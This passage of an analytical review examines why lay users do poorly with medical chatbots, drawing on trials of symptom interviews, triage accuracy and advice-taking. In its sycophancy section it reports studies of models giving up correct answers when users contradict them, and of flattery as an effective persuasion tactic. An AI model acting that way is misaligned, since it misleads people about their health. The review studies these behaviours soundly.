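The pair also does not show how common such contradictions were. Bean and colleagues call the pair an extreme case. Their sample of 30 conversations contained only one with GPT-4o about this vignette, so at least one of the two must have come from outside the sample.

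The conversations contained other errors that had little to do with symptoms users left out. In two of them, the model gave a correct answer, then added incorrect ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term in the user's message that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other, instead of considering a range of causes. In one conversation, the model recommended calling a partial US phone number and also Australia's emergency number, although all the participants were in the UK.

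These cases count against the idea that users only needed to say more. The models alone coped well with the irrelevant details in the vignettes, perhaps because they could weigh each one against the full account. A user who passes on an irrelevant detail and only some of the symptoms gives the model a picture that is distorted as well as incomplete. Inconsistent answers, like omissions, also make a relevant condition less likely to come up, so the first drop in the table reflects both those inconsistencies and users' mistakes.

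Some users coped with the models' errors. In a conversation about the kidney stone vignette, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

### How users chose among the suggestions

The remaining fault arose after the chatbot answered. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that users named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Someone who picked suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' judgement added very little.

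The University of Oxford's press release says users received a mix of good and bad information and struggled to tell the two apart. This is fairer to users than saying they ignored correct advice, because the chatbots gave them mostly wrong options and left people without medical training to choose among them.

Part of the loss also came from users shortening the list. They named 1.33 conditions on average, while the chatbots had suggested 2.21. Even if every condition they named had come from the chatbot, they would have dropped about 40% of the suggestions, and some of those would have been correct. The instructions asked for all the conditions that users considered relevant to their decision, but it is natural to answer such a question with the one or two that seem most likely. A few of these users may have considered the right condition but left it out.

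Accounts from the research team differ slightly on what happened to the correct suggestions. Payne wrote for Gavi that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they summed up. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025), an article for the British Medical Association's magazine about an earlier version of the paper, reported that the chatbot had often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but that by the end the user no longer considered it a real possibility. A clearer summary at the end of the chat might help users who overlooked or forgot a diagnosis, but those who rejected it need a reason to take it seriously.

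The trial's count of mentions cannot distinguish users who ignored a chatbot's advice from users who followed it to a wrong answer. The extraction step looked for any condition named in a reply, so a condition that the chatbot mentioned in passing counted as much as one it put first. A user who dropped a correct diagnosis that the chatbot had called unlikely would therefore appear in the figures as someone who had failed to use a correct suggestion. So would a user who went along with the chatbot when it moved from a correct answer to incorrect ones, as it did in two of the 30 transcripts.

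Users' explanations of their choices give only limited evidence of how they decided. When the researchers asked for reasons, two users appeared to have judged the chatbot as they would a person. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

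## Whether a chatbot can draw out symptoms by asking questions

In the Oxford transcripts, users often left out facts that mattered, and the models often answered without asking for them. Doctors face the same problem with every new patient and deal with it by asking questions, which is called elicitation. Developers can instruct a chatbot to do the same.

### How a medical interview recovers missing facts

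Doctors learn to take a history by working through a standard set of topics, so the patient does not have to know which details matter. They ask where the problem is, when it started, what it feels like, how bad it is, how often it comes, and what makes it better or worse. Then they ask about other symptoms, existing illnesses, family history and recent exposures.

Asking questions also reveals which symptoms a patient doesn't have. People rarely volunteer that they have no fever, but a doctor who learns this can consider infection less likely. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies estimating that the patient's history alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses.

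A developer turns a chatbot into an interviewer by adding a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. One of the prompts in the SymptomAI study listed the topics above and included instructions to ask at most two questions at a time, skip anything the user had already answered, and give diagnoses after no more than six turns.

The limit of two questions seems sensible given two conversations printed in the paper. In the one clinicians rated poor, the user typed "Fatigue" and the agent replied with four bulleted questions. The user answered "Headache". The agent sent five more bullets, got one short sentence back, and ended with broad groups of possible causes and advice to see a professional. The user's clinician had diagnosed Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition. In the conversation rated good, the agent asked a person with bladder symptoms for a few details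 at a time, and the person answered nearly all of them. The agent then listed a urinary tract infection first, which matched the clinician's diagnosis.

### Google's SymptomAI study

SymptomAI was a research prototype that Google ran inside the app for its Fitbit wearables from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 US users enrolled, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the agent, which all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash but had different instructions.

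| Version | What the agent did | Right diagnosis among its suggestions | Compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Responded as it normally would, but only on health | Shown only in a chart | – |
| Fixed canonical | Asked a set list of history questions | 77.51%, together with flexible canonical | P = 0.003 |
| Flexible canonical | Covered the same topics in its own words and dropped irrelevant ones | 77.51%, together with fixed canonical | P < 0.001 |
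| Dynamic, live updates | Chose its own questions and showed its five best guesses at every turn | 72.07%, together with dynamic, final output | P = 0.003 |
| Dynamic, final output | Chose its own questions and gave diagnoses only at the end | 72.07%, together with dynamic, live updates | P = 0.022 |

To score the agents against people's actual conditions, the researchers asked participants to report any diagnosis from a healthcare professional. Participants reported either straight after the conversation or two weeks later, and 1,228 gave a usable answer. The percentages in the table come from 517 of these cases, which three family doctors judged.

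For each case, two of the doctors read the transcript with the AI's suggestions removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third doctor ranked their lists and the AI's without knowing who had written which. That doctor then saw the diagnosis the participant had reported and marked a list correct if any of its five entries matched.

All four guided versions did significantly better than the base version. The agents that followed the standard topics scored about five points higher than those that chose their own questions, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.235). Gemini therefore seems to have conducted a reasonable interview without a script, though there is no sign that choosing its own questions helped.

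The AI's lists also beat the doctors'. The third doctor ranked the AI's list first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance, according to *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), a Google research blog post with the same title as the paper. But the doctors worked from someone else's interview and could not ask their own questions, so the comparison tested how well they read transcripts, not how well they see patients.

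### The size of the advantage

Breda and colleagues write that the guided interviews had "an average of 27.57% higher accuracy" than the base version, but they do not say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The guided versions averaged about 75%, so the base version scored about 59% if the increase is relative (75 ÷ 1.2757) or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

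The paper's significance tests support the percentage-point reading. The 517 cases were spread over five arms, or roughly 100 each. If the base score were 59%, the two dynamic versions would have been only 13 or 14 points ahead on average, which gives a P value of about 0.05 with 100 cases per group. The reported values are 0.003 and 0.022. Such a small gap could produce those values only if the base arm had several hundred cases, and the other four arms account for too many of the 517 to allow that.

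A gap of 25 points would produce values that small even with a base arm well under 100. The base arm may well have been that small, because the researchers prioritized conversations that ended in a list of diagnoses, and the base agent did not always produce one.

One figure is weak evidence for the relative reading. The researchers also used a language model to score all 1,228 cases, including those in the base arm, and it found the right diagnosis on the list in 72.64% of them. If one arm in five had scored 47%, the total should have been nearer 69%. However, the automated scoring was more lenient than the doctors, so this figure does not outweigh the tests. The most likely reading is still a rise from about 47% to about 75%, and even the relative reading leaves a gap of about 16 points.

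### Where the gain came from

Every arm used the same model, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger one. Breda and colleagues also gave the finished transcripts to later Gemini models and asked for new diagnoses. Accuracy improved consistently but only slightly; the better models could do little more with the same information. The researchers could not test whether the later models would have conducted better interviews.

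These results only partly support the argument that better models will not help users. They fit the view that more medical knowledge adds little when the user's account is incomplete. But they count against the idea that communication with users will remain an obstacle, since a page of instructions was enough to change it.

Some of the gain may have come from how the agents listed diagnoses rather than from the questions they asked. The guided agents had to finish with five diagnoses, while the base agent had no required number and gave no list in some conversations. A shorter list is less likely to include the right answer, and the paper does not separate this effect from the effect of the interview.

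Randomisation also protects the comparison from bias less than the number of participants suggests, because the doctors' verdicts cover under 4% of the people who completed a conversation. Participants were included only if they finished the chat, had seen a clinician and reported back. The researchers then used Gemini to remove conversations with too little information for any medical assessment. If the base agent produced more of those, removing them would have made it look better than it was, so the true advantage of interviewing could be larger. Other differences in who dropped out of each arm could have biased the result in either direction.

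The reported diagnoses were uncertain, since participants may have misremembered what their clinician said, or the clinician may have been wrong. Some people already had a diagnosis when they opened the chat, and Breda and colleagues acknowledge that people with long experience of a chronic illness may have described it knowledgeably. That would make the task easier than for someone with a new and puzzling symptom.

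To check whether Fitbit users are unusual, the researchers reformatted survey answers from 1,509 people in a general US panel as chats. Gemini's list contained the right diagnosis for 77.7% of these people, compared with 72.6% in the Fitbit study. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its tables are consistent with each other.) This did not test live interviewing, because the respondents had answered a fixed questionnaire about an illness that a professional had already diagnosed. The result does suggest that a good set of written questions can collect much of the information Gemini needs, which is also the idea behind symptom checkers' question lists.

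### What SymptomAI did not measure

The study scored the agent's list of diagnoses but not what users concluded from it. This matters because at least as much of the Oxford trial's loss in accuracy occurred after the chatbots had named a relevant condition as before. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to laypeople giving incomplete or misrepresented information, which does not account for the loss after a condition was named.

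A list of five diagnoses may even make it harder for the user to choose the right one. In the automated scoring of all 1,228 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list 72.64% of the time but listed first only 43.16% of the time, so a user who believed the top suggestion would have been wrong more often than right. The Oxford users did little better than chance when choosing from much shorter lists.

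The researchers also did not score the level of care. The guided agents had instructions to recommend immediate care where the symptoms clearly warranted it, but in most versions this advice came at the end, with the diagnoses. An agent that followed those versions literally could ask someone with a sudden, terrible headache several rounds of questions before mentioning a hospital.

SymptomAI also had no group that used a search engine or a health service's website, so it cannot show whether an interviewing chatbot would match the Oxford control group at naming conditions. It does show that one way of setting up Gemini produced better lists than another. All the authors worked at Google, which makes both the model and the app. They say they will share de-identified conversations and the doctors' evaluations with qualified researchers, who should then be able to check the comparison between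 arms.

### How people react to being questioned

An interview only works if people answer, and someone who wants a quick reply might find the questions annoying. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Better Health Conversations* with Wayfinding AI, another Google chatbot, which later became the basis for SymptomAI's dynamic versions. They ran three rounds of interviews with 33 people in the US and then a larger comparison with 130, all of whom brought their own health questions.

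In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a version of the chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. All ten answered its questions, and one said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

The second round went less well. The researchers used a version that gave long answers and put its questions in the middle or at the end, and only one person in ten answered them directly. The others asked about something else or corrected the chatbot's wrong assumptions. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Telling a chatbot to ask more questions may therefore help very little if they come in the middle or at the end of a long answer.

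For the main comparison, the researchers moved Wayfinding AI's answer into a side panel and left only its questions in the chat. Each of the 130 participants used both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The first reply contained no question in 90.1% of conversations with the ordinary model and 4.2% of those with Wayfinding AI. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged about five turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary model.

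Participants rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but showed no clear preference between the two chatbots for a future question. The study measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and the researchers told participants not to act on what they read. The chatbots differed in layout as well as behaviour, so the ratings reflect both. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions.

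SymptomAI fills part of this gap by measuring accuracy. Together, the two studies provide fair evidence that people with real symptoms will put up with an interview of about five or six turns, and that the interview gives the model useful information.

### Whether chatbots ask without special instructions

Few people will give a general chatbot a page of instructions on how to take a medical history, so its default behaviour matters more to the public than what it can do with such a prompt. Breda and colleagues say that all the major consumer chatbots let the user lead the conversation and do not insist on gathering information before suggesting diagnoses.

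Models newer than those in the Oxford trial still tend to answer too soon, at least when nothing in the message looks alarming. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) studied premature closure, a doctors' term for settling on a conclusion before there is enough information to support it. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 using 861 questions from HealthBench, including some where doctors had judged that a good answer needed more context.

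When such a question contained no obvious danger sign, the models gave specific guidance anyway in 81% of cases on average. GPT-5.4 did best, at 73.2%, and DeepSeek R1 worst, at 96.1%. When the question suggested an emergency, the average fell to 19%, with a range of 5.0% to 35.8%.

The lower figure for emergencies is reassuring, but it depends on the user mentioning the danger sign. Leaving out that a headache came on suddenly, as one Oxford participant did, can make an urgent question look harmless, and the models rarely asked follow-up questions when a question looked harmless.

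The 81% figure warrants some caution because language models did the marking, although the judges largely agreed with one another. An early answer is also not always harmful. A person who asks about a trembling hand may be well served by a list of common causes and advice to see a doctor, even if a few questions would have narrowed down the cause.

Handler and colleagues then added a prompt that told the models to ask for clarification when context was missing, escalate possible emergencies and hold back when uncertain. The rate of premature answers fell in every model, but only by 4 to 8 percentage points over the whole set. In the small experiment by Hua and colleagues, by contrast, the models stopped opening with self-care advice when they were told to ask questions first.

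The two tests counted different things, but the wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference in results. Handler's prompt left the model to judge whether information was missing, which these models apparently do badly. An instruction to ask before answering, like the ones in SymptomAI, removes the need for that judgement, but it also delays the answer for people whose first message was already complete.

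### When patients leave things out or make them up

Even when a chatbot asks good questions, the answers may be wrong, vague or incomplete. Tests of AI interviewers differ greatly in how much they include such answers. At one extreme, MAI-DxO, the Microsoft diagnostic system described in *Science* in October 2026, works through simulated cases in which every answer is accurate. This kind of test can show whether a system chooses the right next question, but not how it would handle a person who has forgotten when the pain began, or who answers a question about fatigue with the word "headache".

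*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a prototype that allows for some vagueness in users' replies. It picks one of 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association guide and asks the questions on it until it reaches a recommendation, such as self-care or emergency evaluation. It therefore directly addresses disposition, which SymptomAI did not score. The researchers tested it on 37,200 replies written by language models, including hesitant and irrelevant ones, and it handled 99.1% of them acceptably. The 99.1% includes any reply that the system classified as unclear and would ask about again.

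TriageMD was weaker at choosing the flowchart. It picked the right one from the patient's opening statement 84.7% of the time, so roughly one simulated patient in seven would have started on the wrong set of questions. Language models also wrote those opening statements, and real patients' statements may well be harder to match to a flowchart.

In conversations with actors playing patients, Google's interviewing system AMIE made diagnoses at least as accurately as primary care doctors, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google has since tried it with 98 clinic patients, but without a comparison group, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

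*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) is the most systematic test of how chatbots handle difficult patients. It used 85 cases written for medical students' practical exams, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing the patient. The simulated patient cooperated fully in some conversations and in others followed a script to withhold facts, ramble, deny that anything was wrong, or invent symptoms. For example, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo might falsely report slurred speech and blurred vision, which point towards a stroke. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the doctor and could ask questions for up to 20 turns.

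With cooperative patients, the models reached the right diagnosis in 69% to 91% of cases. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped 22 cases that none of the models could solve. Rambling patients did not lower accuracy. Patients who withheld facts lowered it by 9.9 percentage points on average, and those who invented symptoms lowered it by 22.4 points. Inventing symptoms was the only behaviour that significantly reduced the accuracy of all five models.

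The figure for withholding is more relevant to the Oxford findings, since participants there mostly left things out and had little reason to invent symptoms. A drop of ten points is modest next to the average 26-point loss in that trial between the models alone and their conversations with participants. However, the MedDialBench models kept asking questions, which the Oxford models often did not do.

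Luo and colleagues conclude that exhaustive questioning recovers withheld information but cannot make up for false information. Their results support the claim about withheld information when measured by the number of facts recovered, but much less clearly when measured by diagnostic accuracy. With cooperative patients, DeepSeek V3.2 asked questions for 18 turns on average and drew out 83% of the facts, more than any other model, but diagnosed only 74% of the patients correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after 11 turns with 73% of the facts and diagnosed 91% correctly. When patients withheld facts, accuracy fell by about 8 and 12 percentage points for the two models that asked the most questions, and by about 9 for Claude Opus 4.6, which asked the fewest.

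Asking more questions is therefore not always better, and real users, unlike simulated patients, can tire of answering. Even the shortest of these interviews averaged more than nine turns, nearly twice as many as people with symptoms exchanged with Wayfinding AI. A chatbot for the public has to find the decisive fact in its first few questions, before the user stops answering.

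## Whether people act on correct advice

A chatbot may get the key fact from the user and reach the right answer, but the user still has to accept that answer, and users in the Oxford study often did not. More trust in chatbots could help, but it would also lead people to follow them when they are wrong.

### How a correct suggestion gets lost

People can easily pass over a correct suggestion when a chatbot also gives wrong ones, as the Oxford chatbots often did. If a reply mentions both migraine and subarachnoid haemorrhage, someone who has heard only of migraine may well pick that.

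A reply can also name the right illness but leave the user unsure what to do. "This could be gallstones, so see a doctor if it gets worse" may be medically correct, but the user has to decide what counts as worse and whether to wait for a GP appointment or go to A&E that night. The Oxford researchers did not measure how often this happened.

Other users arrive with their own guess and often keep it when the AI disagrees. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues gave 81 people eight short descriptions of symptoms each. Participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence, and then a recorded AI voice either agreed with them or argued for another diagnosis. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the voice disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed.

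The researchers interpret the difference as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. That seems too strong, since people have little reason to change an answer that an adviser has just endorsed. The confidence ratings fit that interpretation better, since they rose when the voice agreed and barely moved when it disagreed, although the average after disagreement mixes people who kept their answer with people who switched. The experiment also can't show whether switching was wise, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves, no doctor checked the cases, and no answer counted as correct.

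Distrust may not be the main reason people ignore advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer. In one of the four experiments, people relied on LLM advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. Reliance on the LLMs tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test did no better than guessing, so people may be less willing to defer about something familiar, such as a headache they have had many times before.

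### When following advice makes things worse

Suppose 100 people have to decide where to seek care, and 50 of them would choose correctly on their own. They all consult a system that is right 70% of the time. It gives correct advice to 35 of the 50 people who were wrong, and wrong advice to 15 of the 50 who were right. If people who disagree with the system switch to its answer 40% of the time, 14 people go from wrong to right and 6 go from right to wrong, so 58 end up right. If the system is right only 40% of the time and people switch at the same rate, 46 end up right, fewer than the 50 who would have been right without it.

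| System's accuracy | Right if nobody switches | Right if 40% switch | Right if 80% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| 40% | 50 | 46 | 42 |

In general:

final accuracy = user's accuracy + switching rate × (system's accuracy − user's accuracy)

Following a chatbot's advice more often helps only if the chatbot is right more often than the user. Given the full vignette, the Oxford models chose the correct disposition 56% of the time, compared with about 43% for participants. They did worse at naming conditions, where only about 34% of the chatbots' suggestions were correct, compared with 47% for the control group, which had no chatbot.

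The formula assumes that people accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice. If they can tell the two apart, even a poor system can be useful. With the system that is right 40% of the time, suppose people who disagree with its advice accept it 60% of the time when it is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Then 12 people switch to a right answer, 6 switch to a wrong one, and 56 end up right.

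The Oxford users showed little of this ability. Jones and colleagues found that advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already confident in their own answers.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn which advisers to trust. Participants who found out the correct answer after each conversation later relied 67% of the time on an LLM that had always been right and 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the LLM that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did so 38% of the time. The researchers conclude that these two were equally persuasive.

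Patients mostly resemble the participants who received no feedback. Someone whose headache goes away after a chatbot recommends rest learns very little about the quality of the advice, since most headaches go away on their own.

People who know a subject well may be better at filtering advice. According to Medical Economics, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that adding AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI. That would not happen if they accepted its mistakes as readily as its correct answers. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made its results worse. A strong medical model alone would probably do better than laypeople alone, so adding a layperson would probably make its results worse too, though laypeople could still do better with the AI than without it.

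### Voice, certainty and warnings

Developers can change how a chatbot presents its advice, but some changes appear to do very little. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, against a flat, mechanical one. Participants clearly heard the difference, but it had no detectable effect on how often they changed their diagnosis.

An AI's stated certainty has a small effect on how confident people feel in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), confidence was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Adding an explanation made no difference. People were almost as confident after incorrect advice (5.6 to 5.8 points) as after correct advice (5.8 to 5.9). These ratings don't show whether people changed their decisions, but they suggest that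 people are unlikely to notice bad advice.

The format of the exchange seems to matter more. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an LLM was substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the same answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A chatbot could therefore get more people to follow its advice by flattering them, but this would work equally well when the advice is wrong.

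Warnings carry the opposite risk. By the formula above, a warning that lowers trust in all advice equally would make users of an accurate system worse off. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examines how different ways of communicating risk affect people who use LLMs for health information. Participants saw five kinds of health task, illustrated with real Reddit posts, and rated their trust in LLMs and their confidence in judging when to rely on them. These ratings can show whether a warning makes people more wary, but not whether it makes them distrust incorrect answers more than correct ones.

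A more useful warning would tell users which answers are doubtful. Similarly, when someone needs to go to hospital, a chatbot would plainly state the level of care they need and why, and leave less likely explanations until later. This ought to help when users overlook suggestions or find them unclear, but researchers would have to test it on laypeople and score their decisions against a correct answer.

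### When the chatbot abandons a correct answer

A user may also argue against correct advice, and the model may then change its answer to one that is closer to what the user believes but less accurate. Researchers call this sycophancy.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five open-weight models accepted a user's false claim, using 500 medical questions and 1.2 million trials. In half of the conditions, the model answered the question first, and a scripted user then contradicted it with a false claim. When the first answer was correct, the models gave it up in 6.99% of trials. The rate was 5.05% when the user claimed to be a layperson and 9.01% when the user claimed to be a physician. When the false claim was in the user's first message, the models endorsed it in 2.53% of trials.

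These two rates measure different things, because only the first is limited to cases where a model abandons an answer it has already given. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study using the same collection of questions found more sycophancy when the false claim came first. It is therefore unclear whether a user's theory is more harmful at the start of a conversation or later.

Models differed widely in how often they gave up a correct answer when challenged. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 0.41% of trials, while a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output did so in 14.12%. This suggests that developers can fix this part of the problem. The medical question mattered even more than the model, so a low average may hide a few subjects on which a model easily gives up correct answers.

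For laypeople, a loss of 5% is small compared with the 54% of trials in which Röthlingshöfer's participants kept their own diagnosis after the AI disagreed. The two experiments are too different for a precise comparison, and the scripted users challenged the model only once. Still, people who disagree with correct advice seem much more likely to ignore it than to make the model change it.

Users can also influence an answer without arguing, by asking a leading question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked positive and negative versions of a question about the treatment, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers drew the same conclusion from the evidence in 72.0% of cases, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive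 version twice.

The wording thus accounted for about four percentage points. The baseline is more worrying, because the same question about the same evidence produced different conclusions almost a quarter of the time. Some of those differences were between a definite answer and an uncertain one rather than direct contradictions.

The effect of wording grew over longer conversations, in which the scripted patient mentioned a friend's good experience and then asked for reassurance that the treatment was safe. These questions were about treatments, not symptoms, but "this is just a migraine, isn't it?" is leading in much the same way. Several users in the Oxford study asked closed questions of this kind.

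### Whether doctors do better with stronger models

If laypeople fail to use good advice only because they cannot judge it, doctors should do much better. Researchers have run trials in which doctors used GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.4, so comparing the results gives a rough test of whether stronger models close the gap.

In an early study, published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the median for physicians with access to it.

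In a follow-up trial, physicians answered questions about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of the improvement. Their answers could have caused mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for physicians without GPT-4. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups.

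Both trials used GPT-4, so a stronger model cannot explain why the gap was large in the first and absent in the second. The task evidently matters too. Doctors who have settled on a diagnosis may see no reason to reconsider it, but a plan has many parts, and they can easily add one that the model suggests.

| Trial | Physicians | Model | With AI compared with no AI | With AI compared with AI alone |
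|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 | GPT-4 | 76% against 74%, not significant | 76% against 92% |
| Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, management | 92 | GPT-4 | Significantly better | About the same |
| Wu and colleagues, management | 101 | GPT-5.4 | Significantly better, though the gain was "modest" | Below leading models |

The last trial in the table is the best test of a newer model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses cases drawn from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A later version of the paper adds a randomised study, run in April 2026 with 101 generalist physicians from across the US. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied, and every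 physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians could not favour one condition.

Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions by how appropriate they were and how much harm a mistake could do. A plan's score combined its precision, the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, with its recall, the share of the appropriate actions that it included:

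score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision that covered half of what it should have would score about 64%, so leaving things out lowers the score substantially. More serious errors carried more weight, and any plan with a severe error scored zero.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources (adjusted P < 0.05 for each). Wu and colleagues show the scores in charts, and in the text they say only that the gains were modest. Physicians who used AI outscored those who did not by a wider margin (P < 0.001), but physicians chose whether to use it, so some of that margin may reflect differences in the doctors or the cases. Even with GPT-5.4 available, physicians scored below leading models working alone.

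The chat records suggest that this happened because physicians who used the chat often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Wu and colleagues calculated that if each physician had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plan, the combined plan would have outscored both the physician's and the model's, because the physicians knew things that GPT-5.4 had missed. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not write better plans.

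Some of the gap may come from how people write plans. A busy doctor may not write down an obvious step, and the scoring would count it as missing. Doctors may also have had good reasons for rejecting a suggestion. Accepting everything would not be safe either, because the individual models that Wu and colleagues tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. (Doing nothing would have been potentially severe in 37%.)

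Even so, the study is good evidence that a stronger model does not solve the problem of doctors failing to act on correct advice, at least when they use an ordinary chat window. A different design might solve it. In another trial, 70 clinicians used a system in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 82% to 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Their accuracy with the system was not statistically different from that of the AI alone.

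### Why patients may differ from doctors

These results do not transfer directly to the public. The physicians in Wu's study had the whole case in writing and could copy it into the chat, so the model was not limited to the details they thought worth mentioning. Their task also rewarded complete plans with many parts, whereas someone with chest pain only needs to recognise that the advice is to call an ambulance, and one clear sentence might be enough for that.

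Doctors can also check advice against what they know, and are sometimes right to ignore it. Laypeople have more to gain from accepting good medical advice, because they are more often wrong on their own, but they are less able to spot errors in it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier study of clinical decision support in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect recommendations. A stronger model could therefore help laypeople more than it helps doctors, or its rarer mistakes could harm them more.

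Patients also have reasons to act that a paper exercise lacks, such as fear, cost or a long hospital wait. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms. The interviewees said they used it to get a first idea of what was wrong, judge informally how serious it was, and look after themselves in the meantime. In a separate survey of 546 users, those who rated the AI's explanations more highly were more likely to say that it helped them judge their symptoms sensibly.

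One would expect that from people who trust the AI, whether or not their judgements were correct. The survey was also open only to people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it would tend to miss people whom a chatbot had wrongly persuaded to stay at home.

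## What newer general-purpose models change

Newer models have more room to improve in advising where to seek care than in suggesting what the illness might be, because the Oxford models, when tested without human users, chose the right care option in only 48.8% to 64.7% of cases.

The models' score of about 95% on conditions in the Oxford study still leaves some room for improvement, because naming one relevant condition was enough to count as correct. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a broader test by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, in which models did well at the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms. The researchers tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases during 2025 and revealed each case in steps, according to Fierce Healthcare's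 *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. People who type their first symptoms into a chatbot are at an early step, so a better model could still help them identify possible conditions, although the improvement would barely show in the Oxford score.

### How much better triage could help

Suppose that users who disagree with a chatbot switch to its answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. Starting from the 43% of dispositions that the Oxford participants got right, they would gain:

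| Model's accuracy on disposition | Gain if 40% switch | Gain if 10% switch |
|---|---|---|
| 56.3% (Oxford average) | 5.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 75% | 12.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 90% | 18.8 points | 4.7 points |

The Oxford trial could have missed a difference of about six points, so its failure to find a benefit on disposition is roughly what one would expect from models this weak at triage, even if users took a fair amount of their advice. If a model were right 75% of the time and users behaved the same way, a trial of that size would probably detect the gain.

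GPT-4o fits this explanation less well. It was right 64.7% of the time on its own, so a switching rate of 40% should have produced a gain of nearly nine percentage points, but the result for its arm is consistent with a gain of at most about seven. Either GPT-4o gave worse advice in conversation than it did alone, or its users switched less often. If they rarely switched, a better model would not help them much. At a switching rate of 10%, even a model that was right 90% of the time would add less than five points.

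### Later models tested alone

The longest series of results covers only OpenAI's models. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 of them, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 vignettes from real people who had asked an online community whether and where to seek care. Two doctors classified 2 cases as emergencies, 30 as needing a doctor but not urgently, and 13 as needing only self-care. Each model classified every case ten times, using the same three levels.

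The most accurate model was o1-mini, at 74%, and the least accurate was GPT-4.1-nano, at 44%. Newer models were no more accurate overall. (An earlier version of the study, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, covered 16 models and put o1-mini at 78%.)

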